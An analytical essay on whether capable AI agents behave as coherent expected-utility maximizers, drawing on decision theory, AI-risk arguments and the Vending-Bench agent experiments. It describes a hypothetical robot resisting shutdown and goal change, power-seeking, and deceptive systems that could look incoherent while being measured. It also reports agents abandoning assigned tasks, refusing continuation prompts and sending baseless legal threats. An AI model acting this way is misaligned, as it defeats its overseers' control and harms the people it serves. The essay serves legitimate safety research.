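# Long-Horizon Incoherence in Language-Model Agents and the Coherent-Optimizer Premise

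## The coherent-optimizer premise and the agent failures set against it

Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger people depend on the coherent-optimizer premise, the claim that a sufficiently capable AI system will pursue stable goals as an expected-utility maximizer does. An expected-utility maximizer assigns a number to each possible outcome and picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest probability-weighted average. The main statements of the premise date from 2007 to 2017, when nobody could yet give an AI system an open-ended job and leave it to work.

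Developers now do that routinely with agents built on language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. Many of these agents have behaved quite unlike the system the premise describes. They have drifted from the task, repeated themselves for hundreds of steps, forgotten orders they had placed and reversed their own decisions. Researchers disagree about what follows from this, partly because they do not always have the same premise, or the same failure, in mind.

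### Expected utility and the money pump

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, explains the idea at length in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), and one of his examples concerns fruit. Suppose an agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers it a trade: it hands over an apple, and a fair coin decides what it gets back, an orange on heads or three plums on tails. Keeping the apple is worth 1. The trade is worth

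0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75,

so the agent trades. That case is easy, since both sides of the coin beat an apple. Cut the tails prize to a single plum and the agent may well come out behind, but the average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and an expected-utility maximizer still trades. Weight the coin so that heads comes up only one time in five, and the average falls to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8. Now it keeps the apple.

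These numbers are utilities. Doubling all of them changes no choice. They do not prescribe what an agent should want, and the agent need not represent them internally. Yudkowsky illustrates the last point with a hospital administrator who has a fixed budget and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Training nurses in hygiene would cost $10,000 and save an expected hundred lives, while a liver transplant would cost $1 million and save one. If he buys the transplant and skips the training, he could have saved more lives by moving the money. Once no reallocation would save more lives, an observer can describe his choices by a single price per life (leaving aside options too large for the remaining budget), even if he would never think of one.

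The usual argument for expecting an agent to fit this pattern is the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it strictly worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 to get something it prefers. Starting with A, it pays $1 to exchange A for C, another $1 to exchange C for B, and a third to exchange B for A. It then has A again and is $3 poorer. No set of numbers could describe these preferences, because A's number would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. Yudkowsky's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, published on the explanatory site Arbital, gives the example of a passenger who takes $50 taxi rides around Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose and ends up back in Berkeley, $150 poorer.

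A circle of preferences is a crude mistake. The Allais paradox, a famous experiment on human choice, involves a subtler one. Most people who can have $1 million for certain, or a 90 percent chance of $5 million, take the sure million. Ask another group to choose between a 50 percent chance of $1 million and a 45 percent chance of $5 million, and most go for the $5 million. Let winning nothing have utility 0, and write u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of the two prizes. The first choice requires

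u(1) > 0.9 × u(5).

The second requires 0.45 × u(5) > 0.5 × u(1), and doubling both sides gives

0.9 × u(5) > u(1),

which contradicts the first. Someone who holds both preferences is open to a small swindle. A coin toss will decide whether they get nothing or play the first pair of gambles, and a switch, currently set to the sure million, determines which gamble of the pair they play. Before the toss they are in effect choosing between the 50 and the 45 percent chance, so they pay a penny to throw the switch. If the toss goes their way, they are choosing between a sure million and a 90 percent chance, so they pay another penny to throw it back. They have spent two cents and the switch is where it was.

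People who use these examples usually support them with coherence theorems, which are said to show that an agent that does not maximize expected utility can make choices that are worse by its own standards. The theorem they cite most comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, and it sets four conditions on preferences between gambles. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two gambles. Transitivity means that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. Independence means that mixing the same third gamble into both options, at the same odds, does not reverse its choice. Continuity means that a small enough chance of something much better or much worse never overturns a preference. An agent meets all four conditions exactly when it chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of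 some utility function. The taxi passenger violates transitivity, and the Allais choices violate independence. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that this or any other theorem shows what people in AI safety have taken it to show, but the argument for the premise is easier to follow with that objection set aside for now.

### From consistent choices to stable goals

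Inconsistency may be common even if it harms the agent, and people often show it in laboratory experiments. The premise therefore needs a reason why a capable AI system would have got rid of it, and its defenders give different reasons.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, argues from self-improvement. A system that can rewrite its own software benefits from a good rewrite for the rest of its existence. But a rewrite that accidentally changed its goals would be disastrous by its present standards, because every later action would serve the wrong goals. The system therefore has reason to work out exactly what its goals are, write them down as a utility function, and protect that function from tampering. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his presentation, adds that markets and evolution select against irrational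 behaviour, but only the kind that some competitor is currently exploiting. A system that examined its own design could also look for weaknesses nobody had exploited yet, and would fix those that took few enough resources to fix. In the limit, it would behave as a rational economic agent. Omohundro thought this would happen to almost any sufficiently powerful system, whether it was built with neural networks, theorem provers or something else.

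Yudkowsky's version does not depend on self-modification. The pressure toward consistency can come from programmers who would rather not pay for circular taxi rides, from a training process that rewards agents for avoiding them, or from the agent itself once it has lost the $150. The argument does not require anyone to value rationality for its own sake. The losses are easy to see and prevent, so almost any strong, general optimization should tend to remove them. Perfect consistency would take more computation than any real agent has, so Yudkowsky expects even an advanced agent to contain some inconsistencies. But he claims that people will not be able to name a large one in advance, because any inconsistency simple enough for us to foresee is also simple enough for the agent to have eliminated. A companion article, Arbital's *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, adds that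 an agent powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably have been through this kind of optimization, either because the practical ways of building one involve it or because the agent would apply it to itself.

The Arbital articles also list ways in which the argument could fail. Some training process might produce great capability and still overlook a particular inconsistency. Some inconsistencies might not disadvantage the agent, so there would be no pressure to remove them. Developers might also get a powerful system by applying large amounts of computing power to known algorithms, and then prevent it from modifying itself. That last exception was written before large language models existed, but it partly resembles how companies now make them, although their training also applies a good deal of optimization. Yudkowsky even warns developers against a safety method that would fail catastrophically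 if advanced agents turned out not to be coherent.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) assumes much less consistency. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He argues that an intelligent agent with a final goal has a reason to keep that goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if it still has it later. He calls this goal-content integrity and allows exceptions. An agent might change its goals so that others can trust its promises, because others care what its goals are, because it has a goal about what kind of agent to be, or to free the storage used by a part of its utility function that it will hardly ever need. Bostrom is also less concerned than Omohundro about exploitation. An agent that expects to meet no clever bookmakers, or that refuses to bet, loses little by having some incoherent beliefs, and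 it avoids the effort of sorting them out.

The premise has a demanding version, in which capable systems are nearly consistent in all their choices, and a modest version, in which they keep their goals and pursue them competently. An observation can refute the demanding version without refuting the modest one.

### What the premise does in the argument about risk

Omohundro's standard example, worked through in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), is a chess robot whose utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it wins no more games, so any future in which that happens has very low utility, and the robot acts to prevent it. It also resists an engineer's attempt to make it value checkers, because it would then play less chess. It has reason to acquire computing power to improve its search, and money to buy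 chess books and tutors. Nothing in the utility function counts against theft or murder, so the robot could break into computers, rob banks or kill an engineer who keeps trying to unplug it in order to play more chess. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives and expects them in any advanced system unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Bostrom turns the example into two general theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system might want only to calculate the digits of pi. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate aims are useful for almost every final goal. He lists survival, goal-content integrity, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Modest goals offer only limited protection. Bostrom imagines an expected-utility maximizer whose only goal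 is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep acquiring resources to count them again and again, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) states the case more carefully, in six premises, but keeps the core claim that intelligent agents with problematic objectives would plausibly have incentives to seek power over humans.

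This reasoning depends heavily on the agent's goals staying stable. The robot resists being unplugged today because of the chess games it would win next year, but surviving helps it win those games only if it still wants to play chess then. Similarly, acquiring money doesn't help an agent achieve a goal that it abandons before spending the money. A robot that hid from the engineer one day and helped him find the plug the next might do a lot of damage, but it would not be carrying out a plan to keep itself running. Erratic behaviour in real agents therefore bears on the argument, and people on both sides took an interest in it once such agents existed.

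### Language-model agents

A language model on its own takes in text and produces a continuation. A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, memory and an assigned objective. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the simplest form of this loop. The model receives its objective and a record of what has happened so far, then calls a tool, for example to search the web or send an email. The result comes back as more text, which the model uses to make its next tool call. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, notes, reminders and memory, is called the scaffold.

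A run is one attempt at a task, from the first instruction to the end. A model's context window is the most text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are pieces of text that are on average a little shorter than a word. In a long run, the early part of the record of the work eventually no longer fits in the window, and the agent then has to rely on whatever it wrote down.

A language-model agent gets its objective from a few sentences of text, not from a utility function written into it. The model reads those sentences along with emails, error messages and its own earlier output.

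### Vending-Bench, February 2025

By early 2025, language models did extremely well on short, difficult problems but had not become the digital co-workers that one might have expected. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, had speculated that they lacked long-term coherence. To test for coherence and as little else as possible, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, of the company Andon Labs, chose the job of running a vending machine, where each step is easy and the difficulty comes only from the length.

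The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It uses a search engine to find popular products and wholesalers, and orders by email. The wholesalers are real companies, but another language model writes their replies. A subordinate agent stands in for a human helper and does the physical work of stocking the machine, setting prices and collecting cash. A simple economic model generates the sales, which fall when prices are too high and vary with the weekday, the month and the weather. Every tool call advances the simulated clock by five minutes to five hours. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent fails to pay its fee for ten days in a row. Most runs used about 25 million tokens and took five to ten hours of real time. At each step the model received only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could keep notes in a scratchpad and two databases. The score was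 the agent's net worth at the end, which included cash, money still in the machine, and unsold stock at the wholesale price.

Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person who had not seen the task before did the same job for five hours through a chat interface.

| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold | Share of run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
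| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 0 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 | 65 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 | 13% |

On average, the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned far more than the person did. In its best run, it followed one strategy throughout, tracked each product's remaining stock and average daily sales, and detected that weekends were busier, which the person never noticed. Yet only three of its five runs made money, and in at least one it sold nothing. The comparison with people is weak because it rests on one person's single run. Still, that person thought bankruptcy very unlikely however often they repeated the job, and it is hard to imagine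 an ordinary shopkeeper whose results range from excellent to zero sales.

Most of the collapses began with the same mistake. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected delivery date. When that date came, the agent assumed the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock the machine. Often the delivery was not due until later in the day, so the helper reported an error. Waiting a few hours would have resolved the error, but the agent instead tried to fix a problem that did not exist, and it rarely recovered.

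The most extreme failure occurred in the shortest Sonnet run, which covered about 18 simulated days. The model could not stock the machine and wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the business. It searched for a support team that did not exist, wrote to imaginary executives and then announced that it was closing the business. When the $2 fee was still charged to the account, the model reported it as theft to the FBI's internet crime centre. The scaffold sent its automatic reminder to continue the mission, and the model answered that the business was dead and that the matter now belonged to law enforcement. It gave similar replies to later messages, some citing the laws of physics, and eventually stopped replying. The run continued for nearly 700 messages after the model's first flat refusal.

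Other models failed in different ways. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini misjudged a delivery and later began typing its tool calls as ordinary text, so they did not run. For about 1,300 messages it kept announcing that it would move to the next day. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it was down to its last few dollars when it still had about half its starting money. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It sent him a demand every day, with the notice of legal action shrinking from 30 days to one second. By the end it was demanding $30,926.50 for goods worth $272.50, which he had delivered. Some runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure early on and, several hundred messages later, began writing a story about a despondent vending agent. While writing it, the model reread an old email,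 noticed that the date was later than its failed attempt to restock, and went back to selling.

Models tend to do worse as their input gets longer, but a full context window does not seem to explain the agents' failures. Backlund and Petersson compared, for each of nine models, the average day on which the window filled with the average day on which sales stopped, and found a correlation of only 0.167. Sonnet's sales stopped on day 102, 51 days after its window filled, while Haiku's stopped on day 8, more than three weeks before its window filled. When they tested GPT-4o mini with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, it did worse with the two larger windows than with the smallest, but its performance declined over time even with the smallest.

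Backlund and Petersson take this as a sign that memory limits do not cause the breakdowns. Nine averages are too few to establish that, though they are evidence against growing input length as the whole explanation. A different memory problem is harder to rule out. Once the context window was full, each new message pushed out an old one, so Sonnet may have failed in some runs because it had lost information it needed. It wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never read one back. Lost information cannot explain the failures of Haiku or of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25, although its window did not fill until day 111. The typical error was also a misreading of a recent email, made while the relevant facts were still in the window.

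In a smaller experiment, Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, which should have made the business easier to run. Sales did not rise. Without the fee, the model tended to get stuck in loops, waiting for one day after another, even though lower costs give a profit-seeking agent no reason to stop working.

Later models do far better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder successor, GPT-6 Astra turned the same $500 into about $15,500 on average over a simulated year, and the leading models showed no decline during that year.

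### Three meanings of coherence

Backlund and Petersson use "coherence" to mean keeping a long task on track, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern whether an agent's preferences are consistent. In much of the argument about agents and the coherent-optimizer premise, people confuse these two properties with each other or with plain reliability, so it helps to give each a separate name.

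Preference consistency is the degree to which an agent's choices fit a single ranking of outcomes. A passenger lacks it if they start in Berkeley, keep paying for taxis to the next city around the Bay because they prefer it to the one they are in, and end up back in Berkeley.

Goal persistence is the degree to which an agent keeps pursuing the same objective throughout a run. Sonnet appeared to lack it when it shut its business and refused every reminder to continue. The o3-mini run is harder to classify. The model kept writing out the right next step without taking it, which looks like an execution failure, an error in carrying out an objective the agent still holds.

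Cross-run consistency is how similarly repeated runs of the same task end. Gemini 1.5 Flash had very little, since one of its five runs reached a high net worth while the other four failed within days without making a sale.

An agent can have one of these properties and lack another. Suppose an agent tosses a coin on the first morning to choose between selling cheap snacks and selling expensive drinks, then sticks to its plan for a year. Its goal persistence is perfect, but its results may differ wildly from run to run. An agent that gave up on day 18 of every run would be very consistent across runs but would lack goal persistence.

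The distinction affects what Vending-Bench can show. Money pumps concern preference consistency, but the test never offers an agent the circle of trades needed to check for one. The argument about risk depends mainly on goal persistence. Readers can judge that from the transcripts but hardly from the scores, because a poor score may result from either a lost goal or a mishandled delivery. The scores mostly measure cross-run consistency, and little in the premise directly concerns that.

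People who agree on these facts draw three different conclusions from the failures. Some think the premise is wrong. The essay *Contra “Strong Coherence”* takes this view, arguing that humans and other animals lack this kind of coherence and that deep learning is unlikely to produce it. Others reply that the premise was always limited to sufficiently capable systems, and that the agents of 2025 were not yet capable enough. Still others think language-model agents were never the kind of system the premise describes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* leaves this possibility open, noting that the arguments apply only to creatures with preferences that their own choices might thwart.

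## The view that incoherence counts against the premise

The best-known argument that the premise is wrong predates Vending-Bench. In March 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine-learning researcher then at Google, published *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, an essay about what he saw as an unstated assumption in the usual story of AI catastrophe. He argued that to wreck the world in pursuit of a slightly wrong goal, an AI would have to be both intelligent and "supercoherent", meaning much more consistent in its behaviour than any person or human institution. Humans are apparently the cleverest creatures on the planet, yet they hold conflicting goals, change them over time and constantly undermine their own efforts. He saw no clear sign that clever people do this less than others.

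He had the same impression of language models. He wrote that when one does something unexpected, it has usually done something ill-conceived that slightly changing the prompt or resampling the output would have changed, and that the cause is almost never the pursuit of some other well-defined goal.

He also had a general reason to expect this. Acting only to maximize one utility function is a severe restriction, and he thought it should become harder to satisfy as a system grows more intelligent and therefore more complex. Training on a fixed objective does not solve the problem, because people then use the model for things the objective never covered. For example, they may use a model trained to predict text to run a shop. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, the objective usually isn't fixed even during training, because the system learns partly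 from out-of-date records of behaviour and often alongside a second network that is still learning.

These doubts led him to a hypothesis he called the hot mess theory: more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

### Eleven judges and sixty entities

To test the hypothesis, Sohl-Dickstein recruited 14 people he knew, all of whom had or were working toward a PhD and had done research in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, including GPT-3, ants, an oak tree and the US Congress. Five people, one of whom had also written the list of organisms, sorted all 60 entities by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. Nobody sorted the entities by both qualities or knew the hypothesis, and each judge received them in a random order.

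He told the first group to judge an entity's capability and to ignore, as far as possible, how effectively the entity used it. He asked the second group one question, phrased three ways: how well the entity's behaviour could be explained as an attempt to optimize a single, fixed utility function; how well its behaviour fit a consistent set of goals; and to what degree it was not a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". For machine-learning models, he told the judges to consider how the finished model behaved in use.

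He then averaged each entity's ranks. Among living creatures, organizations and machine-learning models alike, the more intelligent one group ranked an entity, the less coherent the other group tended to rank it. He showed this in plots and gave no correlation coefficient. The three categories did not fall on one line. At the same judged intelligence, machine-learning models were ranked far less coherent than living creatures. He suggested this may be because evolution keeps extra intelligence only where the animal uses it.

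The judges largely agreed about intelligence, but their rankings of coherence often differed widely. Sohl-Dickstein thought the trend was large enough to hold despite these differences, but he acknowledged that the judges might have understood the question in different ways. He called the survey a pilot and its results suggestive rather than definitive.

A comment under RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a later critique of this work, explains what may have gone wrong. The first two phrasings suggest an entity with one specific goal, like a thermostat and unlike Google. The third describes efforts that cancel each other out. Someone who keeps making and abandoning the same resolution is incoherent in that sense, however simple or complicated their goals. A judge who relied mainly on the first two phrasings would rate any entity with many interests as less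 coherent. But having many interests is compatible with the coherent-optimizer premise, because a utility function can cover any number of things, as Yudkowsky's covered apples, oranges and plums.

Readers on the forum LessWrong raised related problems in discussing *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. One pointed out that an oak tree in a box with a lever that dispenses water will not pull the lever when the tree is dry. The tree seems more coherent than a rat only because its behaviour is simpler to describe. Sohl-Dickstein had anticipated part of this, writing that crows may be just as coherent as sea anemones and seem less so because people understand fewer of the things crows do.

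The results for organizations may also come from the way the list was made. Suppose there are 100 organizations, 25 for each combination of clever or not clever and coherent or not coherent, so that the two qualities are unrelated. If the 25 that are neither clever nor coherent stay obscure, a list of familiar names will draw only on the other 75. Every organization on the list that isn't clever will be coherent, but only half of the clever ones will be. Cleverness then appears to go with incoherence, although it doesn't among all 100.

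Another reader checked the data and found little support for the hypothesis among the humans alone. This is weak evidence against it, because the person who listed the humans was unwilling to name anyone unusually stupid and so included only people of average intelligence or above. The same reader noticed that only two of the five judges ranked GPT-3 as more intelligent than an oak tree, which makes it hard to rely much on comparisons between groups.

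The survey shows that a few well-informed people do not associate intelligence with single-mindedness. It provides very little evidence about goal persistence, because the judges never considered whether an entity keeps to one objective throughout a long task.

### Systems that are useful without maximizing anything

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, questions the premise by arguing that people use "goal-directed" for several different things. She does not claim that intelligence makes anything less coherent. The term can mean an expected-utility maximizer, which has an interest in controlling almost everything, since almost everything could help or hinder its goal. For example, someone who wants all things to be red and someone who wants all things to be cubes might seem able to settle for red cubes, but they become rivals when there is too little energy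 for both projects. The term can also mean what Grace calls a pseudo-agent, a system that tends to bring about some outcome but doesn't take every good opportunity to do so.

Every real system is a pseudo-agent, because full maximization would take more computation than anything could perform. The important difference between systems is how far along the scale they are. She puts an ordinary thermostat at one end. A better thermostat might also open and close the windows. Much further along is a system that keeps the room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the owner's culture and building a mining empire. She thinks humans are not very far along this scale, but far enough to be alarming.

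Grace is most interested in systems that fall below humans on the scale but are still very useful. Her example is a household robot built from a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough well-chosen rules, it could reliably tidy a house. It would not look for strange new ways to tidy it, and it would be under no pressure to become more coherent, because none of its rules would lead it to think about improving itself. Grace guessed that machine learning, when she wrote, produced something closer to this robot than to a maximizer, and added that the systems of the day were not the ones people worried about.

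Grace argues against the premise on economic grounds. People want goal-directed AI because they can give it an objective and leave the strategy to it. But if, as the case for AI risk claims, a maximizer with a slightly wrong objective does terrible things, then a weaker one will often do annoying things, and its owners will notice. Buyers should therefore prefer a system that achieves much of what they want with tolerable side effects. Grace compares them to employers, who often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. An AI built to make Walmart profitable might plan strategy and forecast sales without ever considering using nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because its makers didn't design it to behave that way.

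Grace accepts that an incoherent system may be under some pressure to fix itself, which she had written about in 2021, but she doubts that the repairs must produce a sensible result. An agent might prefer apples to bananas, value bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it lowers oranges to the level of pears. Now it prefers apples to bananas, bananas to oranges and pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. Grace suspects that such failed repairs are less common than successful ones, but says she does not know.

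A LessWrong reader of Sohl-Dickstein's essay made probably the best reply to the economic argument, though it was not aimed at Grace. The reader argued that developers select systems for getting things done, which takes coherence as well as intelligence, so less coherent systems will lose customers to more coherent ones. Grace's own example lends this some support. She says that nobody should expect the rule-following robot to pursue tidiness reliably in unfamiliar circumstances, and open-ended jobs consist largely of such circumstances. Even so, the reply establishes less than the premise needs, because competition favours the modest version of the premise much more clearly than the demanding one. Customers who want a shop run well for a year have a reason to pay for an agent that sticks to the job, but no obvious reason to pay for one that would build a mining empire to do it.

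### Dynamical systems and optimizers

In 2026 Sohl-Dickstein, by then at Anthropic, returned to the subject with researchers from the company's fellowship programme. In their paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) mainly report experiments on whether models' errors are consistent from run to run, but they also give reasons to expect incoherence. They call these motivating observations and say they have not tested the mechanism.

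Proponents of this view begin with what a language model is. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to some rule. When a language model writes, its state includes the text so far, and each new word changes the state from which it chooses the next, so the model follows a path through a vast space of possible states. An optimizer is a much narrower kind of dynamical system, one whose path leads toward the best value of some fixed measure, as a ball rolling into a bowl settles at the lowest point. Writing one word after another does not make a language model an optimizer. Someone has to train it both to act as one and to aim at the right target.

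Hägele and colleagues also write that the systems that optimize a fixed quantity have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. Roughly, a system picked at random would have no chance of being one, just as a random point on a ruler has no chance of lying exactly at the halfway mark. In a blog post about the paper, they add that guaranteeing steady progress toward a goal often takes a number of constraints that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the system can vary. More capable models can be in more states and take more actions, so steady progress should become harder to guarantee with scale.

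RobertM thought this argument was so weak that he left the rebuttal to Claude Opus 4.5, one of Anthropic's own models. Claude wrote that systems that produce grammatical English and systems that can do arithmetic also have measure zero among all possible systems. By the same reasoning, nobody should expect a language model to write a proper sentence. Developers use a training process that pushes hard toward useful behaviour rather than picking systems at random, so the share of all possible systems that are optimizers is weak evidence of what training will find.

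Sohl-Dickstein replied that Claude was right and that this was his point, since almost every interesting property is rare in this sense and developers have to work to produce nearly all of them. That answer defends a much weaker claim. If coherence is rare in the way that grammar is, its rarity gives no reason to think that training will fail to produce it, since training produced grammar. The argument also concerns exact optimizers, whereas even Yudkowsky expects advanced agents to keep some inconsistencies. A random point on a ruler has zero probability of falling exactly at the middle, but a one-in-five chance of falling within a tenth of the ruler's length on either side. Showing that exact optimizers have measure zero therefore does not show that near-optimizers are rare, though they may still be extremely rare in a space with very many dimensions.

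RobertM also objected that AI companies are already making the "considerable effort" that Hägele and colleagues say coherence would require, because they are trying to build systems that solve very hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answered that companies work to reduce the total amount of error and put no real pressure on the split between consistent mistakes and random variation. He expects models to act more like optimizers of their training targets as they improve, but he is interested in the form their failures will take. This distinction is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal, because where random variation causes most of the failures, a company can't reduce total error very far without reducing the variation too.

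The last step concerns time. Random variation usually builds up over a run, Hägele and colleagues argue, unless something corrects it. A simple model shows how much difference correction makes. Suppose each step of a task pushes an agent off course by a random amount with a variance of 1, independently of the other steps. Without correction the variances add up, so after 100 steps the total is 100 and the agent is typically about 10 units off course. Now suppose that at each step the agent first halves its existing deviation. Halving a deviation divides its variance by four, so the variance V settles where

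V = V/4 + 1, which gives V = 4/3.

The agent stays about 1.2 units off course however long it works.

The argument therefore depends on whether agents correct themselves. Hägele and colleagues are pessimistic because one good way to reduce random error is to average many attempts, and an agent acting in the world usually cannot undo what it has done and try again. But correction does not always require undoing anything, since a shopkeeper who has ordered too many crisps can order fewer next week. Some of the agents in Vending-Bench failed to make corrections of this kind, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reread an old email, saw its mistake and went back to selling. Pursuing a goal competently consists largely of noticing deviations and making up for them, so assuming that deviations go uncorrected is close to assuming that the agent pursues its goal incompetently.

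Hägele and colleagues make an important exception for a case that worries them, in which developers train a model toward a badly chosen objective. As the model becomes more capable, both its random variation and its consistent departures from that objective may shrink toward zero. The mistake in the objective would remain and would account for most of what went wrong. A very capable system would then consistently pursue the wrong thing, as Omohundro and Bostrom feared, although the fault would lie in what its developers had asked for.

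### Whether incoherence makes a powerful system safe

Sohl-Dickstein's essay concludes that people should worry less about an AI that takes over the world and more about something like industrial accidents. In the LessWrong discussion, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that this conclusion would not follow even if the essay's survey were perfectly accurate. He rewrote the essay from the point of view of an amoeba who is told not to fear humans because they are so incoherent. People routinely kill amoebas with soap and bleach, mostly without noticing, and the amoebas' greater coherence does not protect them. Congress may rank near the bottom for coherence, but its laws still bind Americans. He argued that inferring safety from incoherence requires showing that coherence falls fast enough to outweigh the growth in power, and that nobody had shown this.

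Sohl-Dickstein had raised the possibility himself. He suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80 percent of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a capability of 100 that applies only 20 percent coherently has an effective capability of 20. The second agent is more effective despite being less coherent. He thought researchers should determine by experiment which factor has the larger effect.

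Sohl-Dickstein's defence is that incoherence changes the kind of danger. An AI with a consistent wrong goal might seem cooperative until its goal and human interests diverge, whereas an incoherent one would show its faults throughout development. RobertM replied in the comments on his own post that a deceptive system could look incoherent but friendly for as long as people were measuring it. He had also asked why he should feel reassured by a model that makes very few errors, just because almost all of them are inconsistent. Sohl-Dickstein called that a much better position to be in, because if such a model pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, other copies would probably not share the goal, and the model itself might not keep it for long.

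This argument is a good answer to threats that depend on a stable or shared goal. A chess robot that resists being unplugged must still have the same goal next year, and many copies of a system must share a goal to conspire. David Johnston, commenting on RobertM's post, added that a system with the wrong goal but an extreme ability to achieve things would usually know the best way to reach that goal and take it. Its failures should therefore look alike. A system that picked a new goal at random each day would undo its own work and get little done. Frequent inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system is not secretly and competently pursuing the wrong goal, although Johnston did not claim to know how strong that evidence is. The argument does not address gwern's example of the amoebas, because killing them with bleach takes no long-term plan.

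### The strong conclusion and the weak one

These arguments do not establish that the coherent-optimizer premise is false, or that very capable systems will not pursue stable goals. The survey records opinions about entities no more capable than people and their institutions. Grace describes systems that could be useful without being maximizers, but does not show that developers will stop at such systems. The argument from dynamical systems amounts to the claim that coherence takes work, and Sohl-Dickstein himself expects models to become more like optimizers as they improve.

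The weaker claim that greater capability does not automatically bring coherence is much easier to defend. Another commenter on RobertM's post gives the example of Google, which can do far more than it could when it had fewer than ten employees, but whose parts probably work together less well. Similarly, a student who has crammed a textbook can solve more problems than before, but the new knowledge connects poorly to everything else they know. The commenter proposes two terms. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with how well they could after small rearrangements. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together toward some end. Google has probably lost relative coherence since its early days but gained an enormous amount of absolute coherence.

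The demanding version of the premise, on which capable systems are nearly consistent in all their choices, requires high relative coherence, and the examples count against expecting that from capability alone. They do not count against the modest version, which requires only enough absolute coherence to keep a goal and carry it out. The weak conclusion does not refute Yudkowsky's argument either, because he said that coherence would come from pressure supplied by training, programmers or the agent itself. Sohl-Dickstein allowed for this in 2023, when he wrote that sufficiently intelligent systems might examine their own behaviour and make themselves more coherent. He added that people should take it as a warning sign if intelligence and coherence ever began to rise together.

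## The view that incoherence is a temporary gap in capability

Other people agree that coherence has to come from some kind of pressure, and think that AI companies are already applying it. They think the agents of early 2025 became incoherent because they were not yet good at long tasks, and that an agent cannot become good at long tasks without becoming more coherent.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made this case in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), more than a year before Vending-Bench. He was answering people who had noticed that language models did not seem to want much, and who asked when those who had expected goal-driven agents would change their minds. Soares replied that the same models were also poor at large, novel engineering projects and at writing a long series of books with a lot of foreshadowing. He claimed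 that this weakness and the models' apparent lack of wants were more or less the same fact. He thought it would be a contradiction, or at least an extreme surprise, for an AI to succeed at such tasks without wanting more than current models did.

### Wanting as steering

Soares says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings about that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles, whatever goes on inside it. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might begin to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, because it gets there whatever its opponent does.

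According to this argument, an agent on a long task will meet obstacles that nobody planned for, because it sees only part of a large world. To reach its original goal reliably, it must deal with each obstacle and then return to that goal instead of drifting toward a different one, and that is wanting in Soares's sense. Developers are trying hard to build agents that finish long tasks, so they are trying to build agents that want things, whether or not they describe it that way.

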